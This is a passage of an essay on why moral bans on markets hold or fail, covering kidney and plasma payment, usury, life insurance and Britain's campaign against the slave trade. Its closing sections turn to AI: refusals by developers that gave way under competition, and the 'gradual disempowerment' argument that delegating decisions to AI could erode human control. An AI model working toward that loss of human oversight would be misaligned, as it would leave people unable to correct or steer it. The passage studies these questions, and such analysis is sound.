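In late 2017, Elias and colleagues asked 2,666 Americans to choose between the existing ban and a system of paying donors. Each participant considered one of eight systems, which varied in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash or benefits such as tax credits or tuition vouchers) and who paid (a public agency or the patient). Participants chose five times, as the hypothetical number of transplants rose from 19,000 a year, about what surgeons then performed, to 38,000, enough to meet the annual need.

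| Response to payment as supply rises | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always in favour, even with no extra transplants | 46% |
| Opposed at first, then in favour | 18% |
| Always opposed, even if everyone got a kidney | 21% |
| In favour at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

Almost 40% of those who switched from opposing payment to supporting it did so at the first increase, of 14 percentage points. About 15% switched only when payment would meet the entire need.

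Who paid affected support more than how many extra transplants resulted. When a public agency paid, support rose from 64% with no extra transplants to 77% with enough to meet demand. When patients paid, it rose from 49% to 63%. Making patients pay lowered support by about 15 points, as much as a 57-percentage-point increase in transplants would raise it. Participants thought it unfair that richer patients could buy a kidney. Neither the amount paid nor the choice between cash and vouchers made a significant difference. Iran's system, in which the patient pays part of the price, is close to the version Americans like least.

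Overall, 21% never changed their minds, but the share varied with the payment system. It was 10.2% when a public agency would provide $30,000 and 29.6% when the patient would provide $100,000, both in noncash form. Although these people seem to object on principle, about half or more of their opposition may concern the design of the market rather than payment itself.

Elias and colleagues also offered participants a dollar if they let the researchers donate another dollar to a group that favours compensating donors. Of the consistent opponents, 21.4% accepted, compared with 42.9% of everyone else. The difference suggests that the opponents meant what they said. But most of the others also declined, which means many people must have refused for reasons unrelated to payment for kidneys.

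Even if most Americans would accept payment, the ban may survive partly because consistent opponents of payment appear to care more. They were about 50% more likely than other participants to add a written comment at the end of the survey. Most people who might one day need a kidney don't know it yet, while several transplant societies and the World Health Organization have opposed even a regulated market.

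Congress has been more willing to protect donors from losses than to let them gain. In December 2026 the PKD Foundation (2026), an American kidney charity, announced that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to remove insurance and medical-leave barriers for living donors. The official record did not yet show the vote, according to EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026). The *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) would go further by letting people who give a kidney to a stranger claim a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, even if they owe no tax, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The bill resembles the form of payment that Elias and colleagues found least objectionable. It had 60 cosponsors in the House by March 2026, according to a supporters' newsletter, *Update on the End Kidney Deaths Act* (2026), but neither chamber appears to have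 voted on it.

### Coercion, dignity and the case against repugnance

Critics of payment say it would coerce the poor. Roth quotes a response to a proposed payment of $5,000, a sum that would mean little to a chief executive but would equal several months' wages for someone on the minimum wage. Economists usually reply that people take dangerous jobs for money, and that taking away a poor person's best offer does not make him richer. The operation is fairly safe in a good hospital, where about one donor in 10,000 dies. Held, McCormick and colleagues (2018), in *Would government compensation of living kidney donors exploit the poor?*, add that many poor people need a kidney themselves and would gain from a larger supply.

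The reply is weaker against the worry that a legal market would harm people who do not want to sell. A lender might ask for a kidney as security, or a welfare office might tell a claimant to sell one before asking for help. A man in debt can now tell his family that selling a kidney is impossible, but he would lose that excuse if it were legal. A law could forbid lenders and officials from making such demands, but it could do less about pressure from relatives. Spreading payment over several years would attract fewer desperate people.

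The objection from dignity would apply even with all these safeguards. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but held that trading in organs treats the body as an object. The Council of Europe similarly requires that the body and its parts not "give rise to financial gain". Roth invites supporters of payment to consider whether they would also let a willing adult sell an eye, an arm or even a heart, as most of their arguments would allow.

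The Marginal Revolution blog post *Repugnance is Repugnant* responds that Roth is too quick to accept repugnance as a constraint. Many people once found interracial relationships repugnant, and that was no reason to forbid them. In Adam Smith's day, people thought it shameful to act or sing opera for money. The post suggests that letting people die to spare others from feeling queasy about a sale is more repugnant than the sale itself.

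The post is right that disgust needs further justification when thousands of lives are at stake, and the comparison works against people who have no other objection. It is less fair to those who worry about the sellers, because an interracial couple harms nobody, while most of the sellers in Chennai and Iran regretted selling. On the evidence so far, there is a good case for a trial in which a public agency pays donors and looks after them, but not for letting patients bargain with sellers.

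### Plasma from paid Americans

Plasma is the liquid part of blood. Drug companies turn it into medicines such as immunoglobulin, which protects people with weak immune systems, and clotting factors for people with haemophilia. Treating one patient with an immune deficiency for a year can take 130 donations. American rules let people donate twice a week, and companies commonly pay around $50 a time, so a regular donor can earn about $5,000 a year.

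Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia are among the countries that refuse to pay plasma donors. Italy also refuses, but gives employees a paid day off to donate, which may be worth more than the fee an American donor receives. Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic allow fixed payments, usually called compensation.

Most countries that refuse to pay for plasma cannot meet their own needs. The United States supplies about two thirds of the world's plasma for medicines, nearly all of it from paid donors. The European Union gets roughly 40% of the plasma it needs from the United States. Australia imports nearly half of its immunoglobulin. In 2018 a Canadian government panel found that Canadian plasma met only about 17% of the country's need for immunoglobulin, and that paid American donors supplied most of the rest.

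People first objected to paying for plasma partly because of safety. In the 1970s and 1980s, medicines made from the plasma of paid donors, some of them prisoners, infected thousands of people with hepatitis and HIV. Manufacturers have since learned to test plasma and destroy these viruses, and patients in countries that forbid payment now rely on imported medicines made from paid donors' plasma. Opponents now object mainly on moral grounds and because they fear payment would drive away unpaid blood donors.

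The British government would not pay its own citizens for plasma, but it came to own centres that paid Americans for theirs. In the late 1990s, Britain stopped making medicines from domestic plasma for fear of spreading the human form of mad cow disease. It needed a foreign supply, so in 2002 the government bought an American plasma company. It sold most of the business in 2013.

A government that bans payment for plasma on the grounds that payment exploits the poor will find it hard to defend buying plasma from the United States, where the people who sell it are often poor. It could more consistently say that it wants to protect its own voluntary blood service, but it would then be relying on the United States not to adopt the same policy.

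That reliance became a practical worry in 2020, when the pandemic cut American collections by about a fifth. Alberta repealed its ban on payment that year. Ontario kept its ban, but the law exempts Canadian Blood Services, the national blood agency. Under a 2022 agreement with the agency, the Spanish company Grifols now pays donors in Ontario, so the ban no longer prevents all payment. Britain lifted its safety restriction in 2021 and began collecting plasma from unpaid donors. Patients received the first medicines made from it in 2025, when officials hoped to meet about a quarter of the need for immunoglobulin. The EU adopted rules in 2024 that reaffirm unpaid donation but let governments compensate donors at a fixed rate.

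Plasma is much easier to move between countries than kidneys. A company can freeze it, ship it and mix it with plasma from thousands of other people, and the patient receives a bottle of medicine with no visible connection to a seller. A patient who wants to buy a kidney usually has to fly to a poor country, find a surgeon willing to break the law and risk a bad operation.

### Horses sent across the border

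When the United States stopped slaughtering horses for food, almost all of the slaughter moved to Canada and Mexico. The last American slaughterhouses for horses closed in 2007, after courts upheld state bans in Texas and Illinois. According to the US Government Accountability Office, exports of horses for slaughter rose by 148% to Canada and by 660% to Mexico between 2006 and 2010. About 138,000 horses were exported for slaughter in 2010, nearly as many as had gone to slaughter before the closures, and they travelled further to get there.

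In 2006 the House voted 263 to 146 for a bill that would also have banned transporting horses to slaughter, but it never became law. Exports have since fallen to roughly 20,000 horses a year, probably in part because the European Union, a major customer, stopped buying Mexican horsemeat in 2015. It could not be sure that the animals were free of veterinary drugs.

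## Interest, life insurance and the slave trade: moral limits that reversed

The American ban on selling kidneys is only about forty years old, so nobody can say whether it will last for centuries. Older moral limits have had time to reverse, and Roth observed that repugnance can change slowly in either direction. Medieval Christians condemned interest on loans, but lenders got round the ban with ingenious contracts. Many Americans in the 1830s thought it immoral to insure a life until insurers persuaded customers that their product was virtuous. Both practices are now ordinary. The slave trade, by contrast, was an ordinary business in 1750 and later became a crime. After Britain gave it up, it spent sixty years trying to stop its rivals from continuing it.

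### A loan in three contracts

Usury originally meant any fixed payment beyond the sum lent, however small (Munro 2011, *Usury, Calvinism, and Credit in Protestant England*). A church council banned the clergy from practising it in 325, and councils in the eighth and ninth centuries extended the ban to everyone. By the thirteenth century theologians considered it a mortal sin.

Koyama's *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'* sets out their reasons. The lender gained without working or taking a risk, and charged for time, which belonged to God. The theologian William of Auxerre admitted that lending at interest could benefit the community, but still called it theft. The Church also intensified its campaign while rates on commercial loans in the Italian cities were falling, from 20–25% in the early thirteenth century to 7–15% between 1250 and 1350. Neither lower rates nor public benefits removed the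 objection, so it was one of principle.

Merchants still needed credit, so they looked for lawful contracts with the same effect as a loan at interest. The Church let a partner in a business share its profits because he might also lose his money. Merchants exploited this exception with the triple contract.

Suppose Hans, a cloth merchant in Augsburg, wants 100 florins for a year, and Piero has the money. Piero invests it as a partner, and both men expect his share of the profit to be about 12 florins. Hans then insures Piero's 100 florins against loss, in return for 4 florins of that expected profit. Finally, Piero sells Hans the other 8 florins of expected profit for a guaranteed 5.

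Church law allowed partnerships, insurance and sales. When Piero, an investor, makes all three contracts with Hans, a cloth seller, Hans receives 100 florins now and must pay 105 in a year, whether or not he sells any cloth. Piero has made a loan at 5%, and no longer takes the risk that was supposed to justify his profit. In 1515 the theologian Johann Eck defended contracts of this kind in a public debate at Bologna, with the support of the Fuggers, a banking family. In 1586 Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed the investor's capital.

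Merchants also used bills of exchange, borrowing in one currency and repaying in another, so that the lender could hide the interest in the exchange rate. In a cruder scheme, a lender sold the borrower some trivial object for 120 florins, payable in a year, and at once bought it back for 100 in cash. The Vatican condemned this scheme in 1679. The Church had always taught that usury depended on the lender's intention, so a disguised loan was still a sin, but a court could examine the terms of a contract more easily than it could establish what the lender intended.

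### What the ban still prevented

Many historians have concluded that the ban was ineffective, but Tan (2002) argues in *An Empty Shell?* that the laws were highly effective and that many contracts lay outside them. Annuities were one such contract. An investor might pay a town 1,000 florins and receive 80 a year for ever, with no right to demand the 1,000 back. In 1250 Pope Innocent IV ruled that this was the purchase of an income and not a loan. Munro finds that merchants who feared for their souls refused to lend to towns and bought annuities from them instead. These merchants seem to have been trying to obey the rule, although the towns still raised the money.

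The ban also prevented some useful transactions. A merchant who held a bill for 100 florins, due in three months, had to wait for his money. He could not openly sell the bill for 98 florins, because the discount would reveal the interest. Munro's evidence from England and the Low Countries shows that such sales became widespread only after both had legalised interest.

Koyama argues that the ban hurt local craftsmen more than international merchants, who could cheaply disguise interest in an exchange rate, while a craftsman who needed a loan had fewer options. The ban thus pushed capital away from domestic industry. In the 2010 published version of the paper, Koyama suggests that the ban lasted partly because it kept out competitors and so enriched rulers, the Church and a few large merchant-bankers. This could explain why powerful people did little to end the ban, but not why lenders who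 gained nothing from it worried about damnation. On balance, the ban survived largely in form only, because lending at interest continued under other names, at extra cost and with less competition.

### How interest became respectable

Luther and most of the early Protestant reformers supported the ban on interest, so the Reformation did not end it. Calvin was the main exception. He allowed interest on commercial loans but not on loans to the needy, which preserved the old concern for the poor.

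In 1540 the government of the Habsburg Netherlands allowed interest of up to 12% on commercial loans. The needs of Antwerp, then northern Europe's main money market, seem a more likely cause than Calvin's view of interest, which Munro thinks may have been partly responsible. Calvin set out that view in a letter dated 1545, and the ruler of the Netherlands, Emperor Charles V, was Catholic.

England legalised interest of up to 10% in 1545, banned it again in 1552 and restored the 10% limit in 1571. In the 1571 Act, Parliament complained that usury had increased under the ban, especially through disguised sales of goods. It then lowered the limit in stages, reaching 5% in 1713, and abolished the limit in 1854. Over three centuries, the meaning of "usury" changed from charging any interest at all to charging too much.

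Moral opinion changed more slowly than the law. England had long allowed interest, but many people in seventeenth-century New England still assumed that usury was nearly always wrong, according to Commonplace, a journal of early American history. The Catholic Church restated its ban in 1745 and did not begin telling priests to leave alone people who charged the legal rate until the nineteenth century. Some of the old objection survives in American states' limits on interest rates and in Islamic banking.

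### Why Americans would not insure their lives

Life insurance was legal in the early nineteenth-century United States, but insurers had to overcome their customers' objections. Many people saw putting a price on a man's life as profaning something sacred, as the sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes in her article *Human Values and the Market* (1978). She also covers this history in her book *Morals and Markets* (1979).

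Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* recounts the objections Zelizer found. One critic asked whether a policy turned "a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction". Religious traditionalists thought a man should trust God to look after his family. Others feared insurance would encourage murder, as fire insurance had encouraged arson. Wives, whom the policies were supposed to protect, were among the strongest opponents. Many thought betting on a husband's death would tempt fate, and saw the payout as "blood money".

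From the 1830s insurers largely stopped presenting a policy as a sound investment and began presenting it as a religious and family duty. They praised the buyer as unselfish because he would never receive the money himself, and accused men who refused to buy of leaving their widows and children to starve. Many companies became mutuals, owned by their policyholders, which helped them look charitable, though their executives still drew large salaries. Insurers also sent agents to persuade people in person. Zelizer argues that a good death came to include providing for one's family through insurance.

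As life insurance sales rose, the total that companies would owe if every policyholder died grew from about $600,000 in 1830 to just under $5 million in 1840 and just under $100 million in 1850, according to the historian Sharon Ann Murphy.

### Persuasion or a better product

Murphy has a more practical explanation. Before 1840, a policy that a man took out for his wife counted as part of his estate. If he died owing $3,000 and left a $5,000 policy, his creditors could take $3,000 of it. A New York law of 1840 let a wife insure her husband in her own name and protected the payout from his creditors, as long as the premiums did not exceed $300 a year. Other states copied the law, and some companies wrote its terms into their charters.

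Murphy also explains the mutual companies differently. After the financial panic of 1837, investors would not put up capital for new insurers. A mutual needed little capital, but it needed many customers quickly, so it advertised and hired agents. Demand was also growing, because more families lived on a salary that ended when the husband died, whereas a farmer's widow could keep the farm. *Protecting Middle-Class Families* finds that families who depended on a regular income increasingly bought insurance during the depression of 1839–43. In *Investing in Life*, Murphy also argues that earlier scholars exaggerated the clergy's opposition.

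Both explanations have some support. Insurers would have had little reason to write about halos and orphans' tears if customers had cared only about creditors. But sales stagnated for most of the 1850s while the moral appeals were still in use, so the appeals could not keep sales growing by themselves. Murphy attributes the stagnation largely to New York laws that required insurers to hold $100,000 in capital. Reframing probably made people willing to consider a product that legal and economic changes had made worth buying.

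The older objection survived in a narrower form. Insurers and courts kept the rule that the person who benefits from a policy must have an "insurable interest", meaning more to gain from the insured person's life than from his death. Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that without such an interest, a policy gave its owner a "sinister counter interest" in the death. But in the same case, the Court upheld a sick man's sale of his policy to his doctor to pay for surgery.

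*The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (Quinn, 2006) describes how such sales became an organised business during the AIDS epidemic. Suppose a dying man sells a $100,000 policy to an investor for $60,000, and the premiums are $2,000 a year. The investor makes $38,000 if the man dies after one year and nothing if he lives for twenty. Many people found this ghoulish. Defenders replied that the money let the dying live their last months in dignity, much as earlier insurers had appealed to the idea of a good death. When the business moved on to policies held by rich old people, its defenders argued instead that the sellers were not in need and that the investors were distant and anonymous.

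### What Britain gave up

People who objected to life insurance could avoid taking part by not buying it. Opponents of the slave trade faced a harder problem, because a country that stopped trading would save few people if its rivals carried the same captives.

Britain had more to lose from abolition than any other country. Its ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole anti-slavery effort cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

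| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |

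These items add up to 1.95%. They match the stated total only without the exports to West Africa, which another item may already include. A bigger uncertainty is that most of the losses are estimates of business Britain would otherwise have done over sixty years. Ships and money that left the slave trade could also earn something elsewhere. But even a quarter of the estimate, about 0.45%, would be nearly twice the share of income rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

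The table also separates the cost of giving up slavery and the slave trade from the cost of enforcing the ban on others. Patrols, diplomacy and courts account for less than 3% of the total. Far more of the cost came from giving up both practices while competitors kept them. Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15% by 1850. About 5,000 British people also died in the suppression campaign, mostly from disease.

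### Closing the loopholes at sea

Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, partly because it expected Britain and France to soon do the same and then put pressure on smaller countries. But after Britain banned the trade in 1807, other traders took over its business, and ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

The Royal Navy could not stop foreign slave traders on its own authority, because in peacetime it had no right to search foreign merchant ships. Britain negotiated treaties, one country at a time, that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. Courts with judges from both countries tried the captured vessels. A slave trader could still escape by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed, often the United States.

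Captains also argued that a ship with no slaves on board was not a slave ship. Britain therefore sought the power to seize ships equipped for the trade, for example with shackles or far more water than the crew could drink. A slaver could change its flag as easily as Piero could rename his loan, but it could not carry hundreds of captives without such equipment. This gave naval officers a kind of physical evidence that a church court looking for usury lacked.

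When negotiation failed, Britain used force against weaker countries. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without permission, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament authorised similar searches of Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and in September Brazil outlawed the slave trade and began to enforce the ban.

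The patrols occupied over 14% of the British fleet at their peak around 1850, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). They captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders shipped about 2.1 million people between 1811 and 1850 alone, so the patrols achieved little by themselves. Brazil's law did much more because it closed the largest remaining market. British force helped bring about the law, but Brazilian politicians had their own reasons, including fear of slave revolts. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

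### Conscience or profit

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian sugar economy was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape reject this, as most historians of the subject now do. Sugar production reached a record in 1805, and Britain's shares of both sugar and the slave trade were rising. Britain also does not seem to have attacked foreign slave traders to protect its own planters. The planters favoured the attacks, but they had little political influence by the 1830s, and most other Britons could expect only higher sugar prices.

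Some supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but they did not organise against it until the 1780s. The historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* stresses this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. Kaufmann and Pape think that religion moved people to act. The core of the abolition movement came from Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, so they were trying to save England as well as the slaves. They also associated the planters with the corrupt elite that denied them equal rights at home.

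They were also politically lucky. In 1807 conservative politicians could support abolition to look responsive without giving up power at home. After the voting reform of 1832, these Protestants made up about 21% of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart, so neither could safely ignore these voters. Profit does not explain the campaign, but politicians who cared less about slavery kept paying for it largely because they wanted office.

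British consumers were less consistent. High duties on foreign sugar kept most slave-grown sugar out of Britain and cost shoppers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. In 1841 a government fell after trying to remove the duties, but in 1846 Parliament voted to phase them out. Demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, and Britain was soon buying slave-grown sugar while its navy chased the ships that supplied the slaves. British mills also kept buying slave-picked cotton from the United States.

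Britain could impose its refusal only on countries it could risk offending. France suspended its search agreement in 1845 because the British seizures had caused so much anger. Britain began searching for slavers off Cuba in 1858 but withdrew after a harsh American response. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during the Civil War, when the slave states had left Congress and Lincoln's government wanted to keep Britain from siding with them.

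## Why some refusals held, and what follows for human control of AI

Britain refused to trade in slaves for sixty years while its rivals profited from the trade. Finland decided to leave the landmine treaty about three years after Russia invaded Ukraine. A comparison of twenty refusals suggests some reasons for such differences. The last column of the table lists the people who gained most from each refusal, because they had the most reason to defend it.

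| Refusal | Pressure to give way | Outcome | Could others see breaches? | Were rivals bound? | Acceptable substitute? | Who gained from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges decide, not risk scores | Weak: backlogs | Held | Partly: scores and rulings are on file | No direct rivals | Yes: scores as advice | Judges, some defendants |
| Human arbitrators sign awards | Moderate: lower fees | Held, perhaps only in form | No: drafts are secret | No | Yes: AI drafts | Arbitrators |
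| Human review of EU loan refusals | Moderate: staff costs | Holds in law, practice unclear | Rarely | Yes, for EU customers | Yes: scores as advice | Wrongly refused applicants |
| No AI therapists in Illinois | Strong: too few therapists | Held only for products sold as therapy | Products yes, private chats no | Within the state | No, only ordinary chatbots | Therapists |
| No robots in charge of children or the old | Weak: no capable machine | Held, hardly tested | Yes | No | Yes: robots that help carers | Care workers |
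| No AI partners for adults | Strong: user demand | Giving way | Rarely | No | Not for many lonely people | Nobody organised |
| No weapons that choose human targets | Strong: jamming, speed | Undecided | Rarely: it depends on software | No | Partly: a pilot marks the target | Civilians |
| Google's ban on AI for weapons | Weak, then strong: contracts | Abandoned in 2025 | Partly | No | Partly: other military work | Employees who objected |
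| Anthropic's two military limits | Strong: lost customers | Held, but rivals took the work | No | No | No | The public |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Strong: rival developers | Abandoned in 2026 | Partly | No | No | The public |
| Submarine limits, 1939 | Strong: Britain's imports | Collapsed within months | Yes, but not the intention | On paper | No | Britain |
| No gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Strong at times | Held | Yes | Yes, by fear of reprisal | Yes: other bombs | Both sides |
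| Landmine ban | Strong near Russia after 2022 | Held for most, five states left | Yes | Not Russia | Not in those states' view | Civilians |
| Blinding laser ban | Weak | Held | Yes | Mostly | Yes: dazzling lasers | Soldiers |
| No payment for kidneys | Strong: patients die | Held, some relocation | Partly: sellers pose as relatives | Almost everywhere | Partly: kidney exchange | Arguably, poor people who might sell |
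| No payment for plasma | Strong: shortage | Relocated | Yes: imports are legal | No | No, only paid plasma from abroad | Unpaid blood services |
| No horse slaughter in the US | Moderate: sale value | Relocated | Yes: exports are legal | No | No, only slaughter abroad | Few besides objectors |
| No interest on loans | Strong: need for credit | Held in form, then dissolved | Rarely: lenders disguised loans | Yes, among Christians | Partly: annuities | Some large merchant-bankers |
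| No life insurance | Growing: salaried families | Dissolved | Yes | No | Partly: savings | Nobody obvious |
| Britain's ban on slave trading | Strong: rivals took the trade | Held and spread | Yes, from a ship's equipment | Not at first | No | Captives |

### What the lasting refusals share

Several refusals held mainly because societies gave up little by keeping them. Courts lose no business by ignoring a risk score, and no robot can yet look after a toddler. Only the refusals of gas, payment for kidneys and the slave trade clearly held under strong pressure.

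Refusing to use poison gas or to allow kidney sales did not put anyone far behind a rival. Britain and Germany each expected the other to retaliate with gas, and no foreign country gains from a ban on kidney sales. But Finland and Anthropic had each promised restraint when a rival had not, and both withdrew their promises.

A substitute also helps a refusal last if it serves the same purpose without the feature people object to, as dazzling lasers and kidney exchanges do. Imported plasma and disguised loans instead supply what the rule forbids. Such workarounds can keep a law on the books for a long time by relieving the pressure to repeal it, but the practice it was meant to prevent continues.

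The visibility of a breach matters only if someone will respond to it, as the Royal Navy did to slave ships. Visibility alone has not kept Canada from buying American plasma or Finland from leaving the landmine treaty.

The slave trade is the biggest exception to the pattern. Britain's rivals were not bound by its ban, Britain had no good substitute for the trade, and the captives who gained from the ban had no vote. Britain kept the ban anyway because neither main party could ignore the voters who supported it, and because the country had the wealth and the navy to persist. The submarine rule is the opposite exception, since it formally bound both sides but failed almost at once. Germany had few merchant ships left to lose, so it had little reason to fear retaliation.

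These patterns are only suggestive, because the twenty cases are not a random sample. Historians write about dramatic successes and failures, and a refusal that collapsed in a week may have left no record. Some cases are also related, such as gas and submarines in the same war. Five yes-or-no features (strong pressure, visible breaches, bound rivals, a good substitute and powerful beneficiaries) can combine in 32 ways, so twenty cases leave at least twelve combinations unobserved. Anyone who already knows the outcomes when judging the features can also find a pattern too easily.

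### Does competition change people's morals?

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can assign people to compete or not. In the best-known one, *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech used healthy mice that a laboratory no longer needed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people watched a video of how a mouse would be killed, then decided alone whether to save it or take €10 and let it die. Of these, 46% took the money. Other participants traded in a market, where a seller with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20. If they made a deal, the mouse was killed. About 72% of sellers who faced one buyer agreed to trade for €10 or less, as did 76% of those in a market with several buyers and sellers.

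Market prices for a mouse's life also fell sharply when there were many traders, according to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013). One explanation, which Falk gave in a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that people in a large market can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't. Szech added that when goods had no moral significance, people made much the same choices alone as in a market, because they needed no excuse.

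Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that the claim about markets was unfounded and that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. Later research found a more specific problem, which was that the traders had repeated chances to sell while the people who decided alone chose only once. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir let both groups choose repeatedly, the difference disappeared. This makes sense if people waver, because someone with a 10% chance of giving in each time has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten attempts.

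Bartling and Özdemir also tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In an early version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to be selfish when no norm existed and someone else would otherwise take the opportunity. In the published version (2023), they conclude only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

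The largest test suggests that competition has a small effect on moral behavior on average. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design online experiments and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. One design measured how much people exaggerated when they reported how many puzzles they had solved and could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, groups of 25 people did a tedious task, in some cases competing for a £10 prize, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

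Competition worsened behaviour by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, a random non-competitor would behave better than a random competitor about 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Results varied widely with the design, and Huber and colleagues estimate that a single new experiment could plausibly find anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. One experiment with mice therefore cannot settle the matter. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no good evidence of harm.

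Members of one of the 45 teams reported in Medical Xpress (2023) that only the losers of their contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. This fits Shleifer's theory that competition leads firms to give up their scruples by making them poorer. But the team found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and had not yet replicated it, and one of 45 teams could easily get such a result by chance.

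### Excuses and selection in AI

Competition can also remove a refusal without changing anybody's morals. Suppose firms that let machines decide have 5% of a market and grow 10% a year faster than firms that keep human reviewers. They will have half the market after about 31 years, or about 11 years if they grow 30% faster, even if the owners of the other firms still believe in human review. The small effect that Huber and colleagues found in an online experiment provides little evidence about this process, because the participants could not go bankrupt.

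AI companies often say that if they don't build a dangerous system, a rival will. They are sometimes right about a particular customer, as when the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. A refusal may then still set an example, but it does not stop the practice. The excuse does more damage when it is only partly true. If each of four developers would slow down provided that two others did, all four can keep going even though none of them wants to, each using the others as its reason.

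If Bartling and Özdemir are right, a clear norm would make this excuse harder to use. A rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is clear enough, but a rule requiring "appropriate" oversight is not. Even under a clear norm, a scrupulous firm may still lose customers to a cheaper competitor unless the rule binds both.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could eventually leave humans with little influence over anything. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott companies, and partly, though less obviously, because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that treats people badly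 enough may run short of money or find that its police refuse orders.

AI could gradually remove that dependence. Companies first use it for tasks and then for decisions, because it is cheaper and faster. Firms and workers who expect this stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes humans less competitive even before the machines arrive. As wages shrink, governments rely more on taxes from AI businesses. A general strike threatens most of a government's income if wages provide 80% of its revenue, but the government can wait out the strike if they provide only 10%.

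Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of some oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not need to tax them. People might still vote, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to suppress a protest.

At first, people might be comfortable and even richer than today, while having less and less say over how the economy develops. In a worse version, AI businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people could no longer afford necessities. Either could happen without an AI seeking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that each decision to delegate may be reasonable even though together these decisions weaken the institutions through which people could change course.

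Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could rescue another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. They recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions but expect such rules to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind others.

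### Objections to the argument

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that income lost by workers would go to the owners of capital, who are also human. As long as AI systems faithfully serve their owners, a small elite would probably become extremely powerful. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose influence, but people outside the elite would still lose it.

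The post also argues that the leaders of a few countries and companies could coordinate to keep control, especially with honest AI advisers, and that a slow process would give them time to react. Agreement is easier among a small number of parties, but only a handful of companies were competing at the frontier when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and even they had not agreed on a pause.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems would collude against humans. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he argues that American and Chinese systems are unlikely to cooperate much and that a decentralised world would have plenty of checks and balances. However, Kulveit and colleagues describe the effects of competition rather than collusion, and rivalry between American and Chinese systems could make those effects stronger.

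*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises such scenarios for leaving out organised resistance, which is a more serious weakness. People may resist a technology well before it arrives, because they respond to what they expect it to do. The votes against AI therapy in Illinois and California show that legislators can move quickly.

However, early losses of influence may be hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Almost everyone accepts AI as an assistant, so opposition may be weakest when limits would be easiest to set. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may not detect a gradual loss of human control until people have given up their authority.

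The historical cases support the early steps of the argument better than the later ones. Oversight became very limited in Israel's reported use of Lavender, and Google and Anthropic both gave up limits that their rivals did not share. But Britain bore heavy losses in its long campaign against the slave trade and remained the leading naval power, which is strong evidence against the claim that those who resist competition are always displaced in the end.

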